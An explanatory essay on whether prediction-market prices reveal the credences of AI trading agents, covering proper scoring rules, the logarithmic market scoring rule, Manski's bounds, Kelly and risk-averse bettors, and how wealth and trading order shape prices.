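# When market prices fail to reflect what AI agents believe

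## What a market price is supposed to say about traders' beliefs

In a prediction market, people or programs trade contracts on a future event. The usual contract, called a Yes contract, pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Its price therefore lies between 0 and 1, and observers commonly read it as the probability of the event. People have run such markets on elections, printer sales and inflation figures. Humans set the prices in most of them, but AI agents (programs built on language models that can act without step-by-step direction) can now trade too.

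Suppose that three AI agents trade one Yes contract on whether a company's profit will exceed a million next quarter, and that trading stops at a price of 0.53. This price could mean that the agents, as a group, think the event slightly more likely than not. But it could also be that two of them think it very unlikely while the third, who has more money, is nearly certain. Or the last agent to trade might have thought the probability was 0.53, while the other two had no effect on the price.

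The observer wants to know each agent's credence, the probability it assigns to the event, as distinct from what it says or bets. Philosophers have long linked credence to betting. On the betting interpretation, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson set out, an agent's credence is its betting rate, the ratio of price to prize at which it would take either side of a bet. An agent that would pay up to 0.70 for a Yes contract therefore has a credence of 0.70.

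*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. It also distinguishes a credence from an elicited probability, the number a model gives when someone asks how likely an event is. A model could give well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes a more practical approach, testing whether one hidden number can account for a model's answers to 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same case. For the most capable models it largely can, and that number can reasonably be called an AI agent's credence.

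### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest prediction exchanges, use order books, which are lists of traders' standing offers to buy and sell that the exchange matches (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, 2026). Which number counts as the price is then partly a matter of convention. If the highest offer to buy is 0.51 and the lowest offer to sell is 0.55, the midpoint is 0.53, even if nobody has traded at that price. An agent with a credence of 0.53 would have no reason to accept either offer.

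An order book also needs a willing buyer and a willing seller. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010), a survey of the field, points to a theorem that rational, risk-neutral traders (those who care only about a gamble's expected payoff) should never trade with one another, because anyone willing to take the other side presumably knows something they don't. Real traders do trade, for fun, to insure themselves, or because they overrate their own judgement. It is less clear why three profit-seeking AI agents would trade.

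An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula after each trade, so an agent can trade on what it knows without needing a partner. The sponsor covers any money the program loses to well-informed traders. The most widely used formula comes from a method for paying a single forecaster.

### From scoring rules to a price formula

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which a risk-neutral forecaster does best by reporting its credence. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the sponsor pays r, the reported probability, if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects to receive 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r. This expected payment grows with r, so the forecaster does best by reporting r = 1 rather than 0.7.

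The Brier rule instead penalizes a report r by its squared error, which is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not. A forecaster with credence p expects a penalty of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². The slope of this expected penalty in r is 2(r − p), so it is lowest at r = p. At a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for a report of 0.9.

The logarithmic rule pays a + b·ln(r) if the event happens and a + b·ln(1 − r) if it does not, where a and b are constants and b is positive. The slope of the expected payment is b·[p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)], which again is zero only at r = p. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier charge never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as r approaches 0 for an event that happens.

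A scoring rule works well for one forecaster, but with three forecasters the sponsor gets three separate forecasts. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, the economist Robin Hanson (2003) avoided this problem by having forecasters share one rule in sequence. Anyone may replace the current report with a new one, and whoever does so collects the new report's score and pays the old one's. The sponsor pays only the difference between the last report's score and the first's, however many people took part.

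With the logarithmic rule this arrangement becomes the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which also works as an automated market maker selling contracts. If traders hold y Yes contracts and n No contracts in total, then

price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and a trader pays whatever its purchase adds to the cost function b·ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The constant b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran markets of exactly this kind with three AI agents each and, in this notation, set b at 100. Starting from 0.50, an agent there would need to buy about 12 Yes contracts, for roughly £6.19, to bring the price to 0.53. A tenfold larger b would multiply both figures by ten. It would also raise the most the sponsor can lose, which for a market that opens at 0.50 is b·ln 2, or about £69 when b is 100.

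An agent should move this price to its own credence because doing so maximizes its expected profit. Suppose its credence is 0.7 and the price is 0.50. Each Yes contract is worth 0.70 to the agent in expectation and costs a little more than the one before. The agent expects to profit from buying until the price reaches 0.70 and to lose money on any contract it buys after that.

| Price at which the agent stops | Yes contracts bought | Profit if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Expected profit at credence 0.7 |
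|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | £18.2 | £22.3 | £6.1 |
| 0.70 | 84.7 | £33.6 | £51.1 | £8.2 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | £47.0 | £91.6 | £5.4 |

The starting price doesn't affect where the agent should stop, because the agent can't control what it owes for the previous report. This argument assumes that the agent has enough money to move the price that far, is risk-neutral, and considers only its current trade. Hanson (2007) adds in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that money must be worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. Chen and Pennock describe how an agent that expects to trade again may bluff by pushing the price the wrong way, letting others follow, and then profiting by correcting them.

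Even when every assumption holds, the price can reflect one agent's opinion rather than the group's. If each of the three agents moves the price to its own credence and none learns from the others, the final price of 0.53 is the credence of the last agent to trade.

### An average, a pooled judgement or a frequency

The economist Charles Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, warned against speaking loosely of a "market probability". He traced the habit to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that a price achieves what a single mind could if it held all the information scattered among traders. Under this property, called information aggregation, the price equals the probability the traders would reach if they pooled all they know. Belief averaging is a different, weaker property, under which the price equals some average of the traders' separate credences. Neither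 property guarantees that the price matches how often such events happen.

An example with two agents shows how much these can differ. Both agents start with a probability of 0.5 that a machine will fail this week. Each then sees a report from a different sensor, and both reports indicate failure. Both agents assume that each sensor is right 80% of the time and that the sensors err independently.

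Each agent now has a credence of 0.80 based on its own report, so any weighted average of their credences is also 0.80. Pooling the reports gives a probability of 0.94, because one report makes failure 4 times as likely as not, and two independent reports make it 16 times as likely as not. Now suppose the agents are wrong about the sensors, which are actually right only 60% of the time. Two reports of failure then make the odds of failure 2.25 to 1, so the machine fails in about 69% of such weeks.

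An LMSR market could close at 0.80 or 0.94. The agent that trades first moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80. If the second agent ignores the price when forming its belief, its credence is also 0.80, so it doesn't trade. If it instead infers that the first agent must have received a report of failure, it combines that report with its own and moves the price to 0.94. In this example, the second price is less accurate because pooling the reports compounds an error that both agents share.

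The two credences alone do not determine the pooled probability. If both agents had read the same sensor, each would still hold 0.80, and the pooled probability would also be 0.80. Hanson makes the general point that many different bodies of evidence can lead to the same probability. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) similarly observes that no aggregate of experts' beliefs can contain more information than the beliefs themselves. A market can do better than averaging only when traders infer one another's evidence from their trades.

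Galanis designed his markets to test for that inference. In the easiest version, each of three agents privately learns one yes-or-no fact, and the contract pays if at least two of the facts are favourable. If all three are favourable, the first agent should move the price to 0.75. The second can deduce the first agent's fact from that price, combine it with its own and move the price to 1, although no agent's private fact alone would justify more than 0.75.

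*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) explains how a price can differ from the true frequency. In a model where the price is a money-weighted average of traders' credences, the gap between the price and the event's true conditional probability is the money-weighted average of the traders' errors. If every trader is right, the price is right regardless of who has the money. The paper also distinguishes getting the probability right from getting the winner right. A price of 0.53 on an event whose true probability is 0.95 favors the more likely outcome but greatly understates its probability.

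Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so researchers test prices across many contracts. About 53% of those priced at 0.53, for example, should pay out. Prediction markets have often done well on this test. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on an economics blog, used this point against Manski, arguing that defenders of these markets had called the price a good predictor of the event and had never said it was the traders' mean belief. That seems a fair reply on behalf of forecasters, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the agents believe, because a good record over many events is compatible with very different sets of credences behind any one price.

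### From credence to bet to price to reading

An observer who infers agents' credences from a price relies on three steps, each of which can fail separately: each agent's credence leads to a bet, the bets produce a price, and the observer interprets the price.

A risk-neutral agent with no other stake in the event should bet when its credence exceeds a threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) defines this threshold for any yes-or-no decision as the loss from wrongly acting divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from wrongly holding back. Buying a Yes contract at 0.53 loses 0.53 if the event doesn't happen, and not buying forgoes 0.47 if it does, so the threshold is 0.53. A language model can misapply the payoffs, or its belief can shift when it faces a decision. To tell these apart, the researchers ask for the model's probability without showing it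 any payoffs, then pose the decision in a fresh conversation and ask for the probability again alongside the action.

The worry that betting can change beliefs is much older than language models. *The Interference Problem for the Betting Interpretation* quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that proposing a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure, much as introducing a charge disturbs the electric field under study. An agent's bet can also differ from its credence without any mistake. A risk-averse agent bets less because it values a gamble at less than its expected payoff. An agent may also bet as a hedge against a loss it would suffer elsewhere. Or it may doubt that it will be paid if it wins. According to *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bet arguably measures the probability that the event happens *and* the prize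 gets paid. An agent with a credence of 0.70 in the event and an independent 90% confidence that the exchange will pay should therefore pay no more than 0.63 for a prize of 1.

Market prices depend on traders' money and the market's rules as well as on their beliefs. A rich agent can move an order book further than a poor one with the same credence. Trading costs also keep some beliefs out of the price. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.56 won't buy at 0.55 if the fee is 0.02. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which uses Kalshi contracts on economic data releases, lists risk premia, fees, spreads, limited depth and stale quotes among the things besides belief that affect prices. In the order-book model of *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026), market makers' quotes on three or more outcomes may not determine a single set of probabilities.

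Observers can interpret a market price in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) takes a price of X cents to imply an X% chance and uses market prices as the best available stand-in for unknown true probabilities. Someone studying the traders might take the same price as their average credence. Each interpretation needs its own evidence, because a market may support one but not the other.

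### Why a bet might still beat a stated number

Simply asking the agents what they believe looks attractive because a market price can go wrong in so many ways, but betting makes a false report cost the agent money. In the LMSR example above, an agent with a credence of 0.7 that pushes the price to 0.80 gives up about £2.80 of expected profit, whereas a false answer to a question would have cost it nothing. The prospect of profit also gives agents a reason to seek out information.

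However, the penalty for small distortions is weak. Stopping at 0.72 instead of 0.70 costs the same agent about 10 pence in expectation, so even a modest outside reason to distort the price will outweigh it. Making money also doesn't prove that a credence was accurate. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 faces a price of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.6. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market, but still makes 0.10 per contract on average because it picked the right side.

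The money may also not matter to an AI agent. A losing bet deters it only if its training or instructions lead it to act to increase its balance. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities models state outright are relatively good measures of the hidden number behind their behaviour, especially in the most capable models. Asking a model for its probability also takes far fewer resources than running a market.

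## Equilibrium theory: how risk attitudes and wealth set the price

In this example, the three agents that trade on the company's profit, A, B and C, have credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.533. The market price equals that mean for one type of bettor, but other types produce a price of 0.50 or 0.567. Sometimes the price is the credence of whichever agent traded last.

Most of these results describe a competitive equilibrium, a price at which the number of Yes contracts some agents want to buy equals the number others want to sell. (Selling a Yes contract at 0.60 amounts to buying a No contract at 0.40.) Each agent is assumed to ignore its own effect on the price. That assumption is doubtful for a market of three agents, so it may help to think of A, B and C as large groups of identical agents.

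### Risk-neutral agents with fixed budgets

A risk-neutral agent whose credence is above the price spends its whole budget on Yes contracts, because each one adds to its expected profit. Suppose each agent has £100. At a price of 0.50, A buys 200 Yes contracts and C buys 200 No contracts, while B expects no profit from either and can stay out. At a slightly higher price B would join C in buying No, and at a slightly lower one it would join A in buying Yes, so only 0.50 balances the market.

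The strength of A's opinion has no effect on the price here. If A's credence fell from 0.9 to 0.55, the mean credence would drop to 0.417, but A would still spend £100 on Yes contracts and the price would still be 0.50.

In a paper circulated in 2004 and published in 2006, Manski derived the general rule that the price equals the share of money held by agents whose credence exceeds it. For example, when Yes contracts trade at 0.70 and No contracts at 0.30, £70 buys 100 Yes contracts and £30 buys 100 No contracts. The two sides match only if the money splits 70 to 30, so agents with credences above 0.70 must hold 70% of it.

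An observer can infer from this which side of 0.70 the money is on, but not how far the credences are from 0.70. At one extreme, the agents on the Yes side have credences barely above 0.70 and everyone else is certain that the event won't happen. The mean credence, weighted by money, is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. At the other extreme, the agents on the Yes side are certain that the event will happen and the rest have credences barely below 0.70, so the mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.91. Any mean between 0.49 and 0.91 is consistent with the same price.

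At a price p, the traders' mean credence can be anywhere from p² to 2p − p². This range is widest at a price of 0.50, where the mean can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and it narrows as the price approaches 0 or 1. A price of 0.95 implies a mean between 0.90 and 1.00. Manski's example was a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003. It traded at 0.75 in October 2002, and other economists had taken that price as the probability of war. Under Manski's assumptions, the traders' mean credence could have been anything from 0.56 to 0.94.

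Letting agents learn from the price doesn't necessarily improve it. If each agent moves its credence part of the way towards the price, it stays on the same side of the price and keeps the same bet. The agents then agree more closely, but the price doesn't change.

The rule also has an odd consequence for small groups. Two agents with equal budgets and credences of 0.9 and 0.6 produce a price of 0.60, as if the more confident agent weren't there. The mathematicians Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale noticed this in 1959, when they proposed using racetrack-style betting pools to find a consensus probability, and called such results pathological. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, first presented in 1997, attribute these results to the fixed budgets. Their own model has no budgets, and agents limit their bets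 because they are risk-averse.

### Log-utility agents

A log-utility agent, or Kelly bettor, chooses the bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. Because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, the agent never stakes everything unless it is certain of winning. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) note in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* the usual argument for betting this way, which is that over a long enough run of gambles, a Kelly bettor will almost surely end up richer than an otherwise identical agent that follows another rule.

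Suppose that an agent has wealth w and credence q, the price is p, and the agent buys x Yes contracts. It ends with w + (1 − p)x if the event happens and w − px if it doesn't. It therefore maximizes

q·ln(w + (1 − p)x) + (1 − q)·ln(w − px)

Setting the slope in x to zero gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

where a negative x means buying No contracts. The bet is proportional to the agent's wealth and to the gap between its credence and the price. In equilibrium the bets of all agents sum to zero, and since p(1 − p) is the same for everyone, the sum of w(q − p) across agents must be zero. Solving for p gives the average credence weighted by wealth. With £100 each, the three agents reach 0.533.

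| Agent | Credence | Purchase at 0.533 | Amount staked | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 147.3 Yes | £78.57 | £168.75 | £21.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 13.4 No | £6.25 | £93.75 | £107.14 |
| C | 0.2 | 133.9 No | £62.50 | £37.50 | £171.43 |

Here the strength of A's opinion does affect the price. If A's credence fell to 0.55, A would bet much less and the price would fall to 0.417, the new mean.

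Many gamblers find full Kelly betting too volatile and stake a fixed fraction of what the formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a credence between the agent's own and the price. At a price of 0.50, a half-Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.9 bets the same amount as a full Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.7. The market price is then the average of the agents' credences, each weighted by the agent's wealth times its Kelly fraction. If A alone switched to half-Kelly, the price would fall from 0.533 to 0.46. An observer who saw only the price couldn't tell whether A had become more cautious, lost half its money or changed its mind. If all three agents used the same fraction, the price would stay at 0.533.

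### Constant absolute risk aversion and opinion pools

Pennock and Wellman study agents with constant absolute risk aversion, which bet the same amount however rich they are. Such an agent's utility from wealth w is −e^(−cw), where a larger c means more risk aversion, and its best bet is

x = (1/c) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

The quantity ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of q, is zero when q is 0.5 and grows without limit as q approaches 1. When the bets sum to zero, the log-odds of the price are an average of the agents' log-odds, with each agent weighted by 1/c.

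The credences 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 have log-odds of 2.20, 0 and −1.39. If the agents are equally risk-averse, their log-odds get equal weight and average 0.27, which corresponds to a price of 0.567. The price is above the mean credence because the log-odds scale stretches probabilities near 0 and 1, and A's credence is closer to 1 than C's is to 0.

Statisticians used both kinds of average to combine expert opinions long before anyone derived them from markets. They call the weighted mean of probabilities a linear opinion pool and the log-odds version a logarithmic opinion pool. A standard complaint was that the weights had no clear meaning, since nobody could say what made one expert "twice as good" as another. In Pennock and Wellman's market, the weights depend on risk aversion, so an agent half as risk-averse as another has twice the weight. If A were half as risk-averse as B and C, the price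 would rise from 0.567 to 0.68.

This explains where the weights come from, but it doesn't make them good weights. Pennock and Wellman suggest that low risk aversion can be read as confidence, but a bold agent may be no better informed than a cautious one.

How much a near-certain agent moves the price depends on the model. Suppose A's credence rises from 0.9 to 0.999. The price stays at 0.50 among risk-neutral agents with equal budgets and rises from 0.533 to 0.566 among log-utility agents with equal wealth. Under constant absolute risk aversion, it rises from 0.567 to 0.863, provided A can cover its losses. In this last model, a completely certain agent would want an unlimited bet, so no price would balance the market unless something else limited the bet.

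Pennock and Wellman also prove that the combined orders of such a group match those of a single agent whose credence equals the equilibrium price and who is less risk-averse than any member. Someone who sees only the group's total demand at each price therefore can't tell three agents that disagree sharply from one that thinks the probability is 0.567.

### How far the price is likely to be from the mean

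The main reply to Manski is *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006). It shows that the price exactly equals the mean credence if traders have log utility, their wealth is unrelated to their credences, they take the price as given, and the event affects their wealth only through the market. It also shows that if everyone agrees on the probability and trades only for fun, the price will settle at the probability they share.

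The price can equal the mean credence even without log utility. This happens if credences are spread symmetrically around the mean and each agent's bet depends only on the gap between its credence and the price, with opposite gaps of equal size producing opposite bets of equal size. These conditions are most plausible when the mean is near 0.5, which is one reason to trust middling prices more than extreme ones as measures of average opinion. This is nearly the reverse of Manski's finding that prices near 0 and 1 are the most informative. The two results are compatible because Manski's bound holds for any distribution of credences, while the symmetry argument applies only to symmetric ones.

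Wolfers and Zitzewitz then ask how large the gap is when the conditions fail. They vary constant relative risk aversion, a scale on which 0 is risk neutrality and 1 is log utility, and where an agent's level fixes the share of its wealth that it bets at given odds. Applying their formula for individual bets to A, B and C, with equal wealth, gives these prices:

| Relative risk aversion | Equilibrium price |
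|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.500 |
| 1/3 | 0.503 |
| 1 (log utility) | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.555 |
| Very high | 0.567 |

As risk aversion rises, the price moves from the risk-neutral result, through the mean, to the logarithmic pool. Agents less risk-averse than those with log utility pull the price towards 0.5, which could produce a favorite-longshot bias, while more risk-averse agents push it away from 0.5.

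The credences in this example are very far apart. In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's simulations, credences were spread evenly over 10 percentage points, and the price was typically within a point of the mean credence unless traders were risk-neutral. Doubling the spread widened the gap between the price and the mean, but the gap was still small at ordinary levels of risk aversion.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried to infer credences from a real price. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 0.55, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that traders' opinions resembled the public's and that credences followed one of three standard distributions. Across a range of utility functions, the implied mean credence was between 0.54 and 0.59. Manski's bound for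 the same price runs from 0.30 to 0.80. Their range is narrower mostly because they assumed a shape for the distribution, and that assumption can't be confirmed from the price.

Data on actual opinions were harder to find, and the best source Wolfers and Zitzewitz had was a free contest in which players gave probabilities for American football games and earned points under a quadratic scoring rule. They compared about 1.4 million of these forecasts with prices from a real-money exchange. Prices were close to the average forecast, and where the two differed, prices were further from 0.5, which is consistent with traders having a relative risk aversion of about 5. When they compared option prices with a survey on stock returns, a value of 1 or 2 fitted best. The contest players weren't the people setting the prices, though, and the analysis left out roughly 40% of the players because they gave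 forecasts of 0 or 1 too often. Wolfers and Zitzewitz say this is not a robust way to measure risk aversion.

Manski suggested in the 2004 version of his paper that his assumptions might be a best case for interpreting prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call them a worst case, and their view seems right for human traders, since few people bet everything they have whenever they disagree with a price. It is less obviously right for AI agents, because an agent that maximizes its expected profit from a fixed budget of play money, as instructed, fits Manski's model almost perfectly. How language models actually treat risk has to be measured.

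Alex Tabarrok, the economist who defended prices as forecasts on Marginal Revolution, also pointed out that Manski didn't show that any other way of combining people's information would predict better. That is true, and Manski's model allows for accurate prices. The price depends on who brings money to the market, and the people who bring the most may have done the most research. In a model by the economist Siemroth, traders decide whether to acquire information before betting. In one numerical example, this made the average forecast bias 10 percentage points smaller than in a model like Manski's with the same parameters.

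Manski advised asking traders what they think. A survey can include people who would never trade, and unlike a single price, it shows how much respondents disagree. If they might answer carelessly when nothing is at stake, the surveyor can pay them using a proper scoring rule.

### What happens when wealth changes hands

With log-utility agents, if A has eight times as much money as B or C, the price becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.79. If C is the rich one instead, the price is 0.30. The credences are the same in both markets, so wealth accounts for the whole 49-point difference. In general, the price exceeds the mean credence by the covariance between wealth and credence, divided by average wealth. If rich and poor agents have the same credences on average, the price equals the mean credence.

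Under constant absolute risk aversion, the price would be 0.567 in both markets, as long as nobody ran out of money. So the effect of wealth on the price depends on risk attitudes too, and knowing who holds the money helps an observer only if they also know how the agents bet.

In a series of markets, agents' wealth changes even if nobody adds or withdraws money. Suppose that the three log-utility agents start with £100 each, trade at 0.533, and the event happens. A then has £168.75, B has £93.75 and C has £37.50. If they trade on an identical but independent question, the price will be 0.688. If the event had not happened, the price would have been 0.357. An observer who took the price for the group's average opinion would conclude from the rise to 0.688 that the agents had become much more confident, even though none of them had changed its credence.

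These shifts aren't arbitrary. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that they follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Imagine an outsider who is sure that one of the three agents has the right probability but doesn't know which, and so gives each a one-third chance. The outsider's probability for the event is 0.533. When the event happens, the chance that A is the right one becomes

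(1/3 × 0.9) / 0.533 = 0.5625

A's share of the group's money is now £168.75 out of £300, which is also 0.5625. The two figures match exactly because Bayes' rule multiplies the outsider's probabilities by the same factors that multiply a Kelly bettor's wealth. These are q/p when the event happens and (1 − q)/(1 − p) when it doesn't. The next price, 0.688, is the outsider's new prediction.

To illustrate this, Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal wealth and fixed credences drawn at random between 0 and 1. The bettors traded repeatedly on an event whose true probability was 0.5. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, after which agents with credences near two thirds held most of the wealth. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds so far in which the event had happened, although no individual agent was learning.

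They also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the price's total penalty over all rounds can exceed that of any given agent by at most ln(1/s), where s is that agent's initial share of the wealth. With three equally rich agents, this limit is ln 3, or about 1.1, however many questions they trade on. Averaged over many questions, the price is therefore almost as good as the best agent's forecasts.

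### When the money follows luck

In the Bayesian interpretation, initial wealth serves as the outsider's initial probabilities, so it should reflect how likely each agent is to be right. An agent that starts out rich because its operator gave it a larger account has a large weight regardless of how likely it is to be right, and it keeps that weight until it loses the money.

Bets can also take a long time to separate skill from luck. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, so B is exactly right. After one Yes outcome, A is still the richest of the three. A would soon lose this lead, because its bets are large and a few No outcomes would ruin it. Agents with similar credences take much longer to separate. If one Kelly bettor has the correct credence of 0.50 and another has 0.55, the less accurate one still has about a one in five chance of being richer after 200 independent questions.

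Even in the long run, Kelly betting can leave the price inaccurate. Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove that when full Kelly bettors with fixed credences bet repeatedly on events with the same true probability, one agent eventually holds all the money. The winner is the agent with the best expected logarithmic score, and the price converges to its credence, even if that credence is inaccurate. Among A, B and C, B wins whenever the true probability is between about 0.34 and 0.73. If the true probability is 0.70, the price starts at 0.533 and converges to 0.50, which is further from the truth.

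This is compatible with the guarantee that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove, because it compares the price with the best agent rather than with the truth. Their simulation had a hundred agents with credences scattered between 0 and 1, so at least one was bound to be very near the true probability, but a market of three agents may have none that close.

Smaller bets can solve this problem. Kets and colleagues simulated two agents with credences of 0.3 and 0.8 betting on events with a true probability of 0.6. With full Kelly bets, the agent at 0.8 took all the money and the price went to 0.8. When both agents staked only 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the average price settled at about 0.6. When the price rose above 0.6, the agent at 0.3 tended to gain money and pull the price back down. When it fell below 0.6, the agent at 0.8 tended to gain money and push it back up. But smaller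 bets also make the market slower to correct itself, since agents who hold too much of the wealth take longer to lose it.

Wealth can fail to track accuracy indefinitely if the traders keep changing. Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, model an economy in which new agents with random opinions occasionally replace old ones, and everyone trades on a signal whose true probability is the population's average opinion. The price is the wealth-weighted average opinion, so it is right only when wealth is unrelated to opinion. But agents that make bold bets and get lucky become extremely rich, and their opinions then dominate the price. The price never settles on the truth, and accurate agents have no lasting advantage. The model is unusual because opinion determines the truth, but any market where operators keep replacing old AI models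 with new ones would share its steady supply of newcomers without a track record.

### Trading with an automated market maker

So far, every trade has taken place at a single market-clearing price. With an LMSR market maker, agents trade one at a time, and each purchase moves the price. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) analyses what happens when the same agents return repeatedly.

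If the agents are risk-neutral and have unlimited funds, the price never settles, because each agent moves it to its own credence. If A, B and C take turns, the price goes 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and so on until the market closes.

Agents with constant absolute risk aversion make smaller moves. Suppose b is 100, the opening price is 0.50, and each agent is just risk-averse enough that its first trade moves the log-odds of the price halfway to the log-odds of its belief. If A, B and C trade once each in that order, the price goes to 0.75, then 0.63, and closes at 0.40. In the opposite order it closes at 0.72. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) shows more generally that when agents arrive one after another and consider only their current trade, the log-odds of the price are a moving average in which the most recent agents count the most.

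If the agents trade repeatedly, however, their order no longer affects the final price. Yu and colleagues prove that the price then converges to a logarithmic pool that includes the opening price, as though it were the market maker's own credence. In the example, the opening price has the same weight as each agent's credence, and the price settles at 0.551 instead of 0.567. Reducing b to 10 would cut the opening price's weight to a tenth of an agent's and bring the final price to 0.565.

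When agents' bets depend on their wealth, the order in which they trade can have a lasting effect on prices, because an agent who trades first gets different prices, and ends up with different holdings, than if it had traded later. Yu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes and two traders, who start with 8 and 12 units of money. With a relative risk aversion of 0.3, the price of one outcome converges to 0.445 if the trader with 8 units goes first and to 0.480 if the other does. With a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the two prices are almost identical. Yu and colleagues also show that the effect of the order disappears as the number of traders grows, if traders arrive at random and their credences and wealth are drawn independently from the same distribution.

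Sethi and Vaughan (2015), in *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers*, approximate the final price in small markets as a weighted average of the traders' credences and the opening price. Each trader's weight is its budget, and the opening price's weight is the most the market maker can lose. In simulations with five log-utility traders, the mean difference between this approximation and the final price was less than 0.01. Leaving the market maker out of the weighted average raised the difference to 0.023.

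For A, B and C, suppose again that b is 100 and the opening price is 0.50, so that the market maker can lose at most £69. With £100 each, the three agents should bring the price to about 0.527. With only £10 each, they should bring it to about 0.510, which mostly reflects the sponsor's choice of opening price. The sponsor can reverse the calculation:

mean credence ≈ [price × (total budgets + maximum loss) − opening price × maximum loss] / total budgets

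This gives a budget-weighted average of 0.533 in both cases. But the formula magnifies errors. With £10 budgets, an error of 0.01 in the approximation becomes an error of about 0.03 in the answer. A sponsor that wants to learn the agents' average credence should therefore give them equal budgets that are large relative to b.

Sethi and Vaughan also warn that individual trades can be misleading evidence of what a trader believes. In one of their examples, a trader with a credence of 0.7 buys contracts cheaply after a pessimist has pushed the price down. When the price recovers, the trader sells some of them to reduce its risk. The price is still below 0.7, so the sale doesn't mean the trader thinks the contract is overpriced. Final holdings are a better guide, because once prices have settled, a trader holds Yes contracts only if its credence is above the price. Even so, the trader with the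 most contracts isn't necessarily the most optimistic, because it may just have bought early at a good price.

### What an observer needs to know

The price equals the agents' simple mean credence, however those credences are distributed, if all of the following hold:

- Every agent has log utility, or every agent bets the same fixed fraction of the Kelly amount.
- Wealth is uncorrelated with credence. Giving every agent the same wealth guarantees this.
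- No agent has an outside stake in the event, and every agent expects to be paid if it wins.
- Agents take the price as given and can trade until none of them wants to trade any more, without fees or limits on their positions.
- The agents trade only with one another, so that no market maker's opening price enters the average.

This is the mean of the credences agents hold when the market closes, and those credences may already include what the agents have learned from the price. If some conditions fail, the observer needs other information.

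| How the agents trade | What the price equals | What else the observer needs to find the mean credence |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility, unequal wealth | Wealth-weighted mean | How wealth and credence are related |
| Different Kelly fractions | Mean weighted by wealth times fraction | How wealth, fractions and credence are related |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | Logarithmic pool | Each agent's risk aversion and how widely credences are spread |
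| Risk-neutral with fixed budgets | Share of money with credences above the price | The shape of the distribution of credences |
| Log utility with an LMSR, repeated trades | Roughly the budget-weighted mean, including the opening price | b, the opening price and the budgets, which must be equal or unrelated to credence |
| Risk-neutral with an LMSR and unlimited funds | Credence of the last agent to trade | The price after each agent's trade |

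Knowing the price and each agent's wealth is not enough to recover the agents' beliefs. Suppose an observer sees a price of 0.79 and knows that the agents have log utility and wealth in the ratio 8:1:1. The richest agent's credence must then be between 0.74 and 0.99, but the other two could believe almost anything, and the simple mean could be as low as 0.33 or as high as 0.91. Fountain and Harrison (2011) conclude in *What do prediction markets predict?* that prediction markets can't be relied on to reveal any interesting statistic of traders' beliefs, and that their properties depend critically on assuming that the traders are alike. That seems right for an observer who has only the price.

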